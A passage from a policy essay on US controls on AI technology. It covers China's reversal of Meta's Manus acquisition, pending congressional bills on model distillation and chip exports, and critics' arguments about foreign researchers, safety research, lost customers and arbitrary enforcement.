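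China recovered the company but could not recover everything Meta had learned. Meta had already built the technology into some of its products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, and its engineers had had months to study it. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning against similar deals. Officials used a security review of foreign investment, not the technology catalogue, for the final order. Limits on the founders' travel also gave them leverage that the American government would find hard to match.

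### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have concentrated on distillation and chips. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the Secretary of State identify companies that extract abilities from American models without permission, and a committee of officials would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List. Sophie Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports the bill but accepts that the companies could get round a listing by opening new accounts. The milder AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced in October, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to define a distillation attack and develop voluntary standards for preventing one (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*).

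The provisions most likely to pass concern hardware. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. No bill requiring licences for sales of training data appears to be pending, and Dagher's proposal would not need one. The new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

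### Whether to try

Supporters of control can point out that few companies know how to train the most advanced models, so the government would have few to supervise. If those models can help an army or break into a power grid, a lead of several months could be worth a lot. As Hansen argues, a wider lead would let American companies slow down and test their models properly, but none of the five designs would require them to do so.

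The supporters also have other priorities. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, says China is closing the gap through smuggling, remote cloud access, distillation and its own chip production. It does not mention lawful sales of data or lessons in how to train a model.

Critics reply first that American AI depends on foreigners. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite a count by the research group MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of top-tier AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories as high as 70 per cent, and conclude that the June directive locked most of the engineers out of their own models. That conclusion goes too far, because many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the EAR do not treat as foreign.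 The share locked out is therefore smaller, but the figures do not show by how much. Classification would affect more of the foreign-born staff, since the government normally clears only citizens. A researcher who cannot get a clearance may go to work in another country and take what she remembers of failed experiments with her.

Controls on methods could also slow safety research. Someone investigating why a model deceives its users may need to know how the developer rewarded it during training, and a licence or clearance requirement would limit whom they could ask. Scher, who favours restrictions, warns that badly drafted ones could damage harmless research. BIS could exempt safety work, but the exemption would be hard to police because some methods serve both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model on people's preferences, for example, began partly as safety research and also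 made chatbots good enough to sell.

Customers may leave if they think Washington could cut them off. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Lohn told a congressional commission that cheap Chinese models reduce the influence the United States would have as the world's supplier (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). But much of that growth must have come before the June directive, and OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised access without borders, but it must have trained the model long before. The risk of losing customers is also a stronger objection to controls on finished models than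 to controls on methods, because foreign customers lose nothing when a laboratory keeps its training methods secret.

The risk that officials would use the controls arbitrarily is harder to address. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that when the Commerce Department dropped its controls on Anthropic's models, it reserved the right to reconsider. By the middle of May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, although none had shipped. A month later, it barred Canadians from using Fable 5. Officials may have had good reasons for each decision, but a company could hardly have predicted both from a published rule. Congress could reduce the department's discretion by letting companies appeal and by requiring BIS to publish its criteria, including exactly which training methods the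 controls cover.
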